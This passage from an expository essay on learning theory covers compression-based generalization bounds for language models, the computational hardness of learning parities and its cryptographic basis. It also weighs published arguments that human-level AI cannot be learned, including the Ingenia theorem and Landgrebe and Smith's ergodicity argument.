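A small change to the counting argument takes account of such preferences. Before seeing the data, give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then allow h a share δP(h) of the total risk of being misled, instead of an equal share for every hypothesis. The sufficient number of examples becomes

m ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

If P(h) is 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of a compressed description of h, the first term is about 0.69 L. Solomonoff's method gives programs the same weights, but here we need only one compressed description, so we don't have to run every program.

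This bound can give different results for the two versions of Zhang and colleagues' experiment. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, and random labels for them take about 166,000 bits to record. A network that reproduces those labels can't be compressed much below that size, so the bound on its error is about 230%, which is useless. If a network of the same design fitted the real labels and compressed to 10,000 bits (an invented figure), the bound would be about 14%.

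Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, were the first to obtain useful guarantees of this kind for language models. They measured loss in bits per token, which is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits. For an ordinary GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the guaranteed loss was 70.76 bits, far worse than guessing. They then trained a version whose weights could change in only a few directions, so it compressed very well. Its guaranteed loss was 12.12 bits, but it often wrote ungrammatical text, and its measured loss on new text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model.

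The problem was that they counted whole documents as examples. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead, using a theorem that allows each token to depend on those before it. With many more examples, they could work with ordinary trained models whose weights they had only rounded.

| Model | What counts as an example | Guaranteed loss (bits) | Loss from guessing (bits) |
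| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, ordinary training | Document | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, trained to compress | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, rounded weights | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per weight | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The 7-billion-weight model's most likely next token is also guaranteed to be wrong at most 47.5% of the time. Simple statistics about neighbouring words can't explain these results. The best guarantee for a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone was 10.5 bits, and the guarantee got worse when the model used more of the earlier tokens, because the tables it had to store grew quickly.

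The guarantee for LLaMA2-70B is weaker than the one for the smaller model because its description is longer and the amount of text was the same. Finzi and colleagues instead used more text for larger models, along with a sharper inequality. In a typical case, their formula limits the gap between training loss and expected loss to about 2.6 bits per token, when the training loss is about 2.9. In tests on models with up to several billion weights, the guarantee improved with model size.

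Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information training puts into a model, and found that it grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights. If that trend continued to a trillion weights, the model would contain about 6 × 10^11 bits instead of 1.6 × 10^13. About 42 trillion examples would then be enough instead of a quadrillion, and 42 trillion is only twice the number of training tokens. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion weights, and they don't know why the models contain so little information. But the estimate shows how much of the original figure came from counting every bit of every weight.

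*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by counting the internal features it uses, about 10,000, instead of its billions of weights. Its guarantee for GPT-2 is 14.84 bits, which is barely better than guessing and much weaker than the 7.61 bits from rounding.

All the token-level guarantees cover only new continuations of passages in the training text, not new passages. Predicting these continuations still tests generalization, because many passages can continue in several ways. Lotfi and colleagues also found that an estimate of the quantity they bound correlates closely with GPT-2 models' performance on other tasks. But none of these theorems guarantees that a model will write a correct program or a sound legal brief.

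### Searching over programs

If short descriptions need few examples, a learner could search all computer programs for a short one that fits. No number of examples fixed in advance is enough for so rich a class, but *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers* (Soloveichik, 2008) showed that a learner can still reach any desired error ε and confidence 1 − δ if it may decide when to stop. The learner runs all programs in parallel and accepts the first one to pass its test. Program i must label (2 ln i + ln(1/δ) + 0.5)/ε examples correctly, so programs later in the list are tested on more examples.

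Soloveichik proved that fixing the target does not limit the number of examples needed by a learner that a computer can run, even though a simple target comes early in the list. For each such learner there is a target such that, for any number of examples, some distribution makes the learner need more with high probability. This happens because the right program may be short but very slow. The learner can't determine whether that program will ever finish, so it moves on to later programs that need more examples.

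A learner with a device that could solve the halting problem would know which programs to wait for. It would then need at most about 139,000 examples to learn a rule with a 1,000-bit program to 1% error with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution. The data therefore contain enough information, and only limits on computation prevent the guarantee.

Programs can also be far shorter than networks that do the same job. A program can check whether an odd number of 400 sensors are lit with a short loop, while the network described earlier needs 399 copies of the same small circuit. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) compares learners that pick the shortest program that fits the data with learners that pick the shortest circuit. For rules with n-bit inputs, the number of examples the program learner saves can grow almost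 as fast as 2^n/n, but the rules that achieve this are extremely slow to compute. If programs must run in polynomial time, the saving can still grow almost in proportion to n. Whether it can grow faster is an open question tied to unsolved problems about circuits.

This suggests that better learning methods could need much less data on some problems. But the result doesn't account for the computation needed to find the shortest program, and it considers only neural networks that never reuse a weight. Transformers apply the same weights at every position in a text, so they already have some of this advantage.

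### Putting a sample bound to use

To apply these formulas, we have to know which hypotheses the learner is effectively choosing between. Suppose a company has a finished trillion-weight model and wants to pick the best of 1,000 instructions for sorting complaints. The class has 1,000 members, because the weights were fixed before anyone saw the complaints. About 9,800 labeled complaints are enough to pick an instruction whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the best one's, with 99% confidence. If the company retrains all the weights on those complaints, the count of 1,000 no longer applies, and the company needs a bound based on compression or a test on fresh complaints.

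The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that supplied the examples. If strangers send 8% of the mail in a mailbox, a filter could have an overall error of 1% and still mislabel 12.5% of the strangers' mail. A model with a low average loss on web text could likewise be unreliable on a rare kind of document that is very important to a hospital.

The tolerable error also depends on the job. To finish 90% of the 500-step projects from the opening section, a system needs an error of about 0.02% per step. Lowering the target from 1% to that level raises the noise-free bounds about 47-fold and the noisy bounds more than 2,000-fold. Forecasters who turn sample counts into computing requirements therefore need to justify their error target as carefully as their estimate of the model's size.

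## Can the answer be found with feasible computation?

The sample sizes in the last section are enough only if the learner can find a hypothesis that fits the examples. A computer can try all 2^20 spam filters, and there was a shortcut for the longer word list. For some other targets, the examples contain enough information to determine the answer, but no known method can find it in a reasonable time.

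The standard example is learning *parity*, which came up earlier as a test of what networks can represent. Each input is a string of 100 random bits. A secret subset of the positions determines the label, which is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The learner sees labeled strings and has to predict the labels of new strings.

### Solving for the subset

A small network can represent any of these rules, since 99 of the two-input exclusive-or circuits described earlier are enough. The learner also needs little data. There are 2^100 possible subsets, or about 10^30, and any two of them disagree on exactly half of all strings. A given wrong subset therefore fits 110 random examples with probability 2^−110, so the chance that even one wrong subset fits them all is below one in 1,000.

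Trying a billion billion subsets per second would take about 40,000 years. But there is a shortcut. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd or even matters, so 1 + 1 = 0. Here is a case with three bits:

- 110 has label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1.
- 011 has label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1.
- 111 has label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the first and last equations cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the subset consists of positions 1 and 3. The same elimination works for 100 bits. According to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), it takes time proportional to md² for m equations in d unknowns, which is about a million steps here.

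### Learning from averages

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent rather than by solving equations. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the average loss, so it uses the examples mainly through averages. In the 1990s Michael Kearns introduced a model of this kind of learning, in which the learner makes *statistical queries*. It can request the average of any quantity computed from an example and its label, and it receives the answer to within some tolerance. It never has access to individual examples.

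A learner can find out almost nothing about a large hidden subset from averages. The label is 1 half the time whether a given bit is on or off. A guess that gets 49 of 50 positions right matches half the labels, the same as a guess that gets none right. The learner therefore can't tell when it is getting closer.

Cleverer queries don't help much. With labels written as +1 and −1, different parities are uncorrelated, like perpendicular directions in space. So for any quantity between −1 and 1 computed from a string, the squares of its correlations with all 2^100 parities add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.001, roughly the accuracy of an average over a million examples, at most a million parities can give an answer that differs detectably from zero. An answer of zero rules out at most those million, so a learner could need about 10^24 queries.

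*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) uses a similar bound for gradients, taken from earlier work. If the hidden subset contains 50 of the 100 positions, there are about 10^29 possible subsets, and the part of the gradient that depends on the right one is typically about 3 × 10^−15 of the gradient's maximum size. A learner would have to average over about 10^29 examples to detect that part above the sampling noise. The paper extends the impossibility result to training on finite samples, but with a realistic number of examples, its theorem rules out success only for far fewer training steps. The proofs also let an adversary choose the small errors in each gradient.

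The bound doesn't cover every form of training. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after a few examples at a time, can learn parities efficiently from a specially constructed starting point. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) notes this exception.

But ordinary training did badly in practice. Wies and colleagues trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model, to compute the parity of a hidden subset containing half the input bits. With 32 bits, it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. There are only about 600 million such subsets, and an ordinary computer could check them one by one in under a minute.

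The difficulty depends on the size of the subset. If only three of the 100 positions matter, there are 161,700 possible subsets, and a learner that uses averages can test each one.

### A little noise

Now suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. For 100 bits, 400 examples still determine the subset with more than 99.9% probability. The right subset matches about 360 of the labels, and it is very unlikely that any wrong one matches even 320.

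Elimination no longer works, because adding equations also adds up their errors. A sum of ten equations is right 55% of the time, and a sum of 50 barely more than half the time. Statistical queries are much less affected by noise, since a few wrong labels only shift the averages, but for large subsets the averages contain almost no information even without noise.

A computer can still solve the 100-bit problem. It draws a batch of 100 examples, solves the equations as if every label were right, and checks the result on other examples. About one batch in 38,000 has no errors (0.9^100), so this takes minutes. With 1,000 bits, each batch needs 1,000 examples, and only about one in 6 × 10^45 has no errors. A better method, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes roughly 2^(n/log n) steps for n bits, which is still far from practical when n is large.

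Cryptographers call this problem *learning parity with noise* and assume that it is hard. In *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), the exact assumption is that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a randomly chosen subset with constant probability once the strings are long enough. The paper uses this assumption to prove that another learning problem is hard.

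### Showing the steps

Parity becomes easy again if the examples include intermediate results. Wies and colleagues split the hidden positions into pairs and give the learner the parity of each pair, then the parity of each pair of those results, and so on up to the final label. With 50 hidden positions, there are 49 results, each the parity of two earlier values.

To work out the first result, the learner has to find the right two of 100 positions, which can be paired in 4,950 ways. The right pair matches the intermediate label every time, while wrong pairs match it half the time. For all 49 results, the learner has to test about 380,000 pairs instead of 10^29 subsets, and it needs only averages to test them. In the experiments, the transformer that had failed on 32 bits learned the task easily once it had these steps.

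Wies and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a simple network can learn from polynomially many examples any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, if the training data include the output of every gate in a circuit for that function.

Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity in a single gradient update if it gets the correct earlier steps during training. It needs somewhat more than d² examples for d bits. However, one of the network's layers is fixed in advance to turn the average of two bits into their parity, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

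A model that builds on its own steps has a harder time because early mistakes corrupt every later step. Kim and Suzuki tested this on 64-bit strings with 32 hidden positions and 100,000 examples. A model trained only on final answers stopped improving almost immediately. Another was also graded on its intermediate steps but never did better than chance on the final answer. Training with graded steps succeeded when a filter blanked out later steps until the earlier ones were informative.

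Arithmetic shows a similar effect. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models added eight-digit numbers with about 35% accuracy when trained on answers alone, and over 99% when trained on the intermediate calculations too.

But somebody has to supply the steps. Teachers and textbooks can supply them for long division, but only someone who already has the key can supply them for a cipher. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few intermediate results would help as much as a complete set. The steps can sometimes come from an easier task. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), a one-layer transformer trained on a simpler problem determines the parity of a whole string by repeatedly applying what it has learned, with no further training. In that task, however, every position counts, so the learner doesn't have to find a hidden subset.

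### Why a general learner would break encryption

The bounds on averages don't rule out a better method that could learn everything small circuits can compute. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that such a method would break standard cryptography. Their argument uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it.

1. An attacker picks random bits and encrypts each one with the public key. This produces as many encrypted messages as the attacker wants, each labeled with the correct bit.
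2. A small circuit with the secret key built in gives the right label for every message, so the target belongs to the class of small circuits.
3. A fast learner that is guaranteed to learn every small circuit would find a rule that decrypts new messages, without ever seeing the key.
4. If the encryption is secure, no such learner exists.

Even a learner that predicted the bits slightly better than chance would break the encryption. The result holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, including a neural network. Kearns and Valiant proved versions of this result for constant-depth threshold circuits, which are essentially networks with a few layers, and for the finite-memory machines that recognise regular languages.

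The theorem shows that if a particular encryption scheme, such as RSA, is secure, then no single fast learner works for all small circuits and all data distributions. But the hard targets it provides are decryption rules, and it gives no reason to think that any everyday task resembles one. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) cites a partial converse, a proof by Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima that certain distributions can be learned well if secure cryptography is impossible. The Ingenia theorem starts from a different result, Hirahara's proof that a certain learning problem is NP-hard.

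### What looks random to a limited learner

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. By the usual measures of information, the long string contains little more than the key, yet it looks like pure noise to a learner with limited time.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) defines two measures of data that depend on how much time the learner has. Both are based on programs that run within a time limit and assign a probability to every possible dataset. The best program is the one that minimizes the sum of its own length in bits and the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure a learner with that much time can use. The average number of bits needed to record the data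 with that program is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what looks random to the learner.

The table applies these definitions to a million bits of several kinds of data, with computation limited to polynomial time. In the parity rows, the strings are taken as given and only their labels are counted. Each parity dataset uses its own randomly chosen subset of 1,000 positions.

| Data | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
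| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternating zeros and ones | Very small | Very small |
| Coin tosses | Very small | About a million bits |
| AES output from a random 256-bit key | Very small, if AES is secure | About a million bits, if AES is secure |
| Correct parity labels | The length of an elimination program | About 1,000 bits |
| Parity labels with 10% errors | Very small, if noisy parity is hard | About a million bits, if noisy parity is hard |

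If the labels are correct, a program can solve the equations after about 1,000 examples and predict all the remaining labels. When some labels are wrong, a learner with unlimited time would need only about 470,000 bits to encode them all, but a learner with limited time can hardly do better than recording each label.

The definition limits how long the program can run but not how long finding the program can take. If the subset were the same in every dataset, a short, fast program could contain it, and the subset's 1,000 bits would count as structure even though no known learner could discover them from noisy examples. Epiplexity therefore measures what a limited learner could use, which may be more than training can find.

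These measures also help explain how computation can produce something worth learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned only from the rules and from games against itself. Its rules and training method have short descriptions, so by the usual measures its large networks contain almost no information. But a player with limited time can't work out all the consequences of the rules, so patterns in the games are worth learning. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity for real data from how the loss falls during training, and use it to help explain why training on text transfers to other tasks more widely than training on images. They can prove only that, under a cryptographic assumption, some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. This lower bound grows far more slowly than the structure in some natural data appears to.

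Fortnow proves a related theorem about trained models. If a fast model predicts a pseudorandom generator's output at least as well as coin-toss probabilities do, its own probabilities must be very close to those of coin tosses. The model therefore does best by treating what it can't work out as random. A model can do the same with the unpredictable parts of real data and still learn the rest.

### How firm the assumptions are

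The bounds on statistical queries are proved outright, but the results on noisy parity, circuits and pseudorandom generators rest on unproved assumptions. Those assumptions would be false if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check was also quick to solve. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't establish them, because it might show only that rare, worst-case instances are hard, while encryption has to be hard to break for nearly every randomly chosen key.

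A widely used assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was proved false in October 2026. It held that every method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n yes-or-no variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm found by its model, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a proof checked in Lean. Every lower bound that relied on the hypothesis lost its support.

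In practice the problem is as hard as before. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

*What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) describes AI-assisted attacks that weakened HAWK, a candidate for a digital signature standard, and a simplified version of AES. The attacks did not compromise any deployed system.

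A result Anthropic published on November 30 came closer to the assumptions behind learning theory. It concerns *learning with errors*, which *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) describes as similar to noisy parity, but with arithmetic modulo a larger number and small errors. Some new encryption standards use versions with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure and takes about n^(log n) steps in the simplest cases, far fewer than an exponential number. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that these structured problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

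CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the weakest settings of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, or on unstructured ones using quantum computers. Noisy parity in its basic form also lacks the structure that the attack exploits.

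The general assumption still stands, because Kearns and Valiant's argument needs only one secure public-key scheme, and when one is broken, others may still be secure. I trust hardness assumptions less than I did a year ago, especially those that depend on a specific algebraic structure. But the attacks so far give little reason to expect that hard learning problems will soon become easy in practice.

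### From random strings to real tasks

How hard parity is to learn also depends heavily on the distribution of the inputs. Suppose each bit is on only 1% of the time instead of half the time, and the label depends on a hidden subset of 50 of the 100 positions. The label is 1 about 69% of the time when a given bit in the subset is on, compared with about 32% for a bit outside it, whether that bit is on or off. About 10,000 examples are enough to identify the hidden positions one at a time, just by averaging the labels of the examples in which each bit is on. Ten percent label noise narrows the gap only slightly, to 65% versus 35%.

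On real tasks, a partly correct rule usually does better than a guess. A spam filter that has found half the suspicious words catches some spam, and a medical student who knows half the signs of an illness makes better diagnoses than one who knows none. In each case a learner can improve through small corrections, which is how gradient descent works. The hardness results apply when a partly correct rule does no better than a guess and the examples don't show any of the intermediate steps.

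Nobody should expect an AI system to learn to decrypt AES, recover a password from its hash or find a large noisy parity from input-output pairs alone, however much data it has. People can't do these tasks either. Someone who suspected a noise-free parity rule could write down the equations and solve them by computer, and so could a language model that can run code.

If people regularly learn a skill from examples, and a computer could in principle simulate how they do it with a feasible amount of computation, then some feasible learner can learn that skill. Gradient descent on final answers might still fail to learn it. A forecast of AI limits based on these theorems should therefore focus on skills that people learn mainly through worked steps that nobody has written down.

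## Testing published proofs that human-level AI cannot be learned

People can't decrypt AES from examples, so a proof that machines can't do it either is no evidence that machines will fall short of people. Some researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim that machines can't learn to do what people do. The most formal attempt appeared in a cognitive science journal in 2024.

### The Ingenia theorem

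Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. The data are flawless records of situations and what people did in them. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many records as time allows and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist. The remaining question is whether Dr. Ingenia can find one in a reasonable time.

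The formal version of this task, *AI-by-Learning*, encodes each situation s as a string of n bits. B is the set of all behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia gets samples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours, along with a size limit K, and has to produce a program A no longer than K for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

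The first term on the right is the score of a program that picks behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) and the method's chance of producing a program that passes can both be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than one over some fixed power of n. For example, suppose situations take 1,000 bits to describe, and a person might show a quarter of all behaviours in each one. With ε(n) = 1/n², a program passes if it picks one of those behaviours 25.0001% of the time.

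The proof that no fast method can do even this relies on a second problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Here a distribution supplies n-bit strings with one-bit labels, and exactly one of two things is true:

- Some fast program of size at most k labels every string correctly.
- No program of size at most k, fast or slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

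If n is 1,000 and c is one half, the extra term is about one in three billion. The task is to determine which of the two statements is true. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the statements are so far apart that it looks easy.

The two problems are connected. Suppose, for example, that success means being right 51% of the time and each run of the learning method has a 1% chance of success.

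1. Assume that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run the method 460 times on new samples. If a perfect program exists, there is a 99% chance that at least one run succeeds.
4. Test the 460 resulting programs on fresh samples. About 230,000 samples are enough to measure every program's accuracy to within half a percentage point, with 99% confidence.
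5. If the best program clearly beats 50%, the first statement is true. If none does, the second is almost certainly true.

The fast method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Most researchers believe this is impossible, even for methods that make random choices. If they are right, no fast method solves AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that building a human-like mind by learning from data is infeasible, and that any AI made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They also rule out assembling such a mind from parts. If engineers could quickly model language, perception and reasoning separately and quickly join the models, they would have a fast way to model the whole mind, which the theorem excludes. The researchers grant that AI systems can look impressive, but say these systems remain "wrong in exponentially many situations".

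### Two meanings of one letter

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that D changes its meaning during the proof. D is the distribution of human behaviour in Dr. Ingenia's task, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method that learns human behaviour might be useless on those other distributions, in which case the third step fails.

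The proof works if AI-by-Learning requires a single method that succeeds on every distribution a fast program can sample from. But then the theorem shows only that some rules are easy to compute and hard to learn, which researchers had known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far more restricted than this full range of distributions. For example, chess players' moves reflect the rules of chess.

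Guerzhoy's simplest evidence is that the proof never uses any fact about people. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, every step stays the same, and it follows that no feasible method can learn to label those photographs. But neural networks have done this since 2012. Success on one finite collection may not show that the general problem is tractable, so Guerzhoy adds an easier task, deciding whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same proof would imply that this task is intractable too, but a learner only has to compare 256 possible thresholds. By the counting formula for finite classes, about 1,000 labeled images are enough for 1% error with 99% confidence.

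This objection seems decisive. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia. Perfect data make the task easier, but having to handle every distribution makes it much harder, so the result is not a lower bound on the real task. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to declaring a particular logic puzzle intractable because it belongs to an NP-complete family. Some puzzles in such a family can be solved quickly, such as those in which every condition mentions at most two variables.

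We can also test the claim that current systems fail to meet the theorem's low standard. Suppose the situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the next token the writer chose. Lotfi and colleagues' guarantee for a language model with 7 billion weights implies that its top guess is right at least 52.5% of the time on new continuations of its training passages. Even if a person might plausibly have continued in 1,000 different ways, a random choice among the model's roughly 32,000 tokens would be acceptable only about 3% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues cite rigorous tests in which AI systems behave quite unlike people. Those differences can be real and important, but a system can have many of them and still do far better than chance.

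A system can also be very reliable and still be wrong in exponentially many situations. If each situation is described by 1,000 bits, there are 2^1000 possible situations, and a system that fails in one out of a billion of them still fails in about 2^970.

### Three obstacles to a repair

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in Computational Brain & Behavior, the journal that had published the theorem. Guerzhoy describes three obstacles that any corrected proof would have to overcome, but doesn't claim that human-level AI is learnable.

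One difficulty is that nobody has a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. A reduction has to turn each hard problem into a case of learning from people, and mathematicians can't verify that without knowing exactly which distributions count as human-like. Requiring only that a fast program can generate the data is too broad, because such a program could also generate encrypted messages or nonsense.

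A second approach would look for hard cases within human behaviour. People can follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so some records of what they do might be as hard to learn from as a cipher. But if the data include what people write along the way, learning may become much easier, as it did for parity. If the data leave out those notes, the task may be hard only because of the omission. Guerzhoy's extreme example is a person who encrypts messages with a secret list of random digits. No learner could predict the output without the list, but this reveals nothing about intelligence. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms or mostly familiar ones, for which the training data may already contain working code.

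The last obstacle to such a proof is inductive bias. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across a whole picture, learn from photographs far more easily than an unstructured search would. Some other bias might suit human behaviour as well as this one suits photographs. Perhaps nobody will ever find one, but a proof would have to show that none exists or that finding one is infeasible.

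The Ingenia theorem's proof was written out in full, which counts in the theorem's favour because it let readers find the gap. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts well-known arguments against language models by what is said to be missing, such as computability or the capacity to represent the answer. A surprising number are claims about learnability, and most were never precise enough to check.

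### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue from the limits of mathematical modelling rather than from computational complexity. They distinguish *logic systems*, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from *complex systems*, such as a person in a society. Complex systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, respond to context and have no fixed set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith hold that every algorithm a computer runs implements a mathematical model, and that mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no computer, however fast, can reproduce the behaviour of a complex system as a whole.

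Their formal argument uses *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. (In the technical definition, any set of states that the process can neither enter nor leave has probability 0 or 1.) A molecule in an undisturbed bottle of water eventually visits every part of the bottle, so following one molecule for long enough gives the same statistics as a snapshot of all of them.

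Landgrebe and Smith take a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% per round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. If many players start with $100 each, their average wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the median player has about 52 cents. Only about 14% of players finish ahead.

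Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, and that a low training error therefore guarantees nothing about the future.

### What changing conditions rule out

The gamble is easy to learn. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out the two multipliers and their odds, and then calculate the average, the median and how much to bet. Wealth is non-ergodic, but the rule that changes it stays the same. In another non-ergodic process, somebody picks one of two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and tosses it forever. The long-run share of heads depends on which coin was picked and never equals the overall average of 50%, but ten tosses are usually enough to identify the coin.

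Landgrebe and Smith concede that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system. The absence of any lasting pattern would make learning impossible, but that is a much stronger condition than non-ergodicity, and their definitions don't establish it for language, medicine or law.

A change in the distribution doesn't remove every guarantee either. If a filter has an error of 1% and at most 5% of the probability shifts to different messages, its error can't rise above 6%. The guarantee weakens as the shift grows and eventually becomes useless. Even then, the learned rule may still be correct, since a program that has learned to add can add numbers that weren't in its training data.

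The statistical argument would also apply to people, since they too learn from the past. Doctors who trained before Covid-19 appeared still found their knowledge of other lung infections useful in treating it. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and regard this ability as the essence of intelligence. But if one physical system can respond adequately to such processes, non-ergodicity alone can't explain why another could not.

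Landgrebe and Smith need to show that brains have some ability that computers lack. As materialists, they accept that any such ability is physical, but they claim that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a whole mind. Even if true, this would limit AI only if a machine needed such a model to do a person's work. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, although its designers didn't model a chess player's brain. Landgrebe and Smith describe language models as partial models that are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output. Their argument gives no way to determine how much of a job partial models can eventually do.

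### Simulated brains and compromised benchmarks

Some defenders of human-level AI argue that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, because the brain is a finite physical system. They rely on a proposal by the physicist David Deutsch that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any such system.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They add that simulating a brain would require its equations and the exact starting state of its roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure in full. This is a good objection to anyone who cites the principle as evidence that human-level AI is coming soon. They also reply that even a perfect simulation would reproduce one path of a non-ergodic system and couldn't predict an open environment. This reply is weaker, because people can't predict their environment perfectly either, and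 a simulation that responded as well as a person would already be human-level AI.

They add that simulation in principle is compatible with their view, because the necessary models can't be obtained in practice. The claim that these models can't be obtained is a forecast about science and engineering, although they present the impossibility of human-level AI as a mathematical result.

Their critique of benchmarks is more convincing. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Several companies' models could also reproduce some reference solutions from memory. When a newer version was released in 2025, using code that models were less likely to have seen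 in training, leading models solved about 23% of its problems, compared with over 70% on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith note that this gap is partly due to the new tasks being harder. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

They accept that a flawed test can't show whether a model has an ability, and that models continue to improve on tests that resist contamination. But they predict that tests using constantly renewed material, held back from training, will show that machines can't cope with sequences of text they haven't seen.

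The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find already counts against that prediction, because nobody had a proof before and so it can't have been in Claude's training data. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that mathematics is a logic system and that the real test is open-ended work among people. That would be a reasonable way to narrow the claim, but the claim would no longer cover every new sequence of text.

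### Systems built to defeat any learner

A theorem about physical systems does establish a limit that more data can't remove. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) consider systems that change state by an unknown rule, x_{n+1} = F(x_n). The state might be the positions of the planets or Arctic ice cover. A learner receives samples of states and the states that follow them.

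The theorem concerns a particular way of describing such systems. Let g be any quantity that we can measure, such as temperature. The *Koopman operator* K turns it into the same quantity one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

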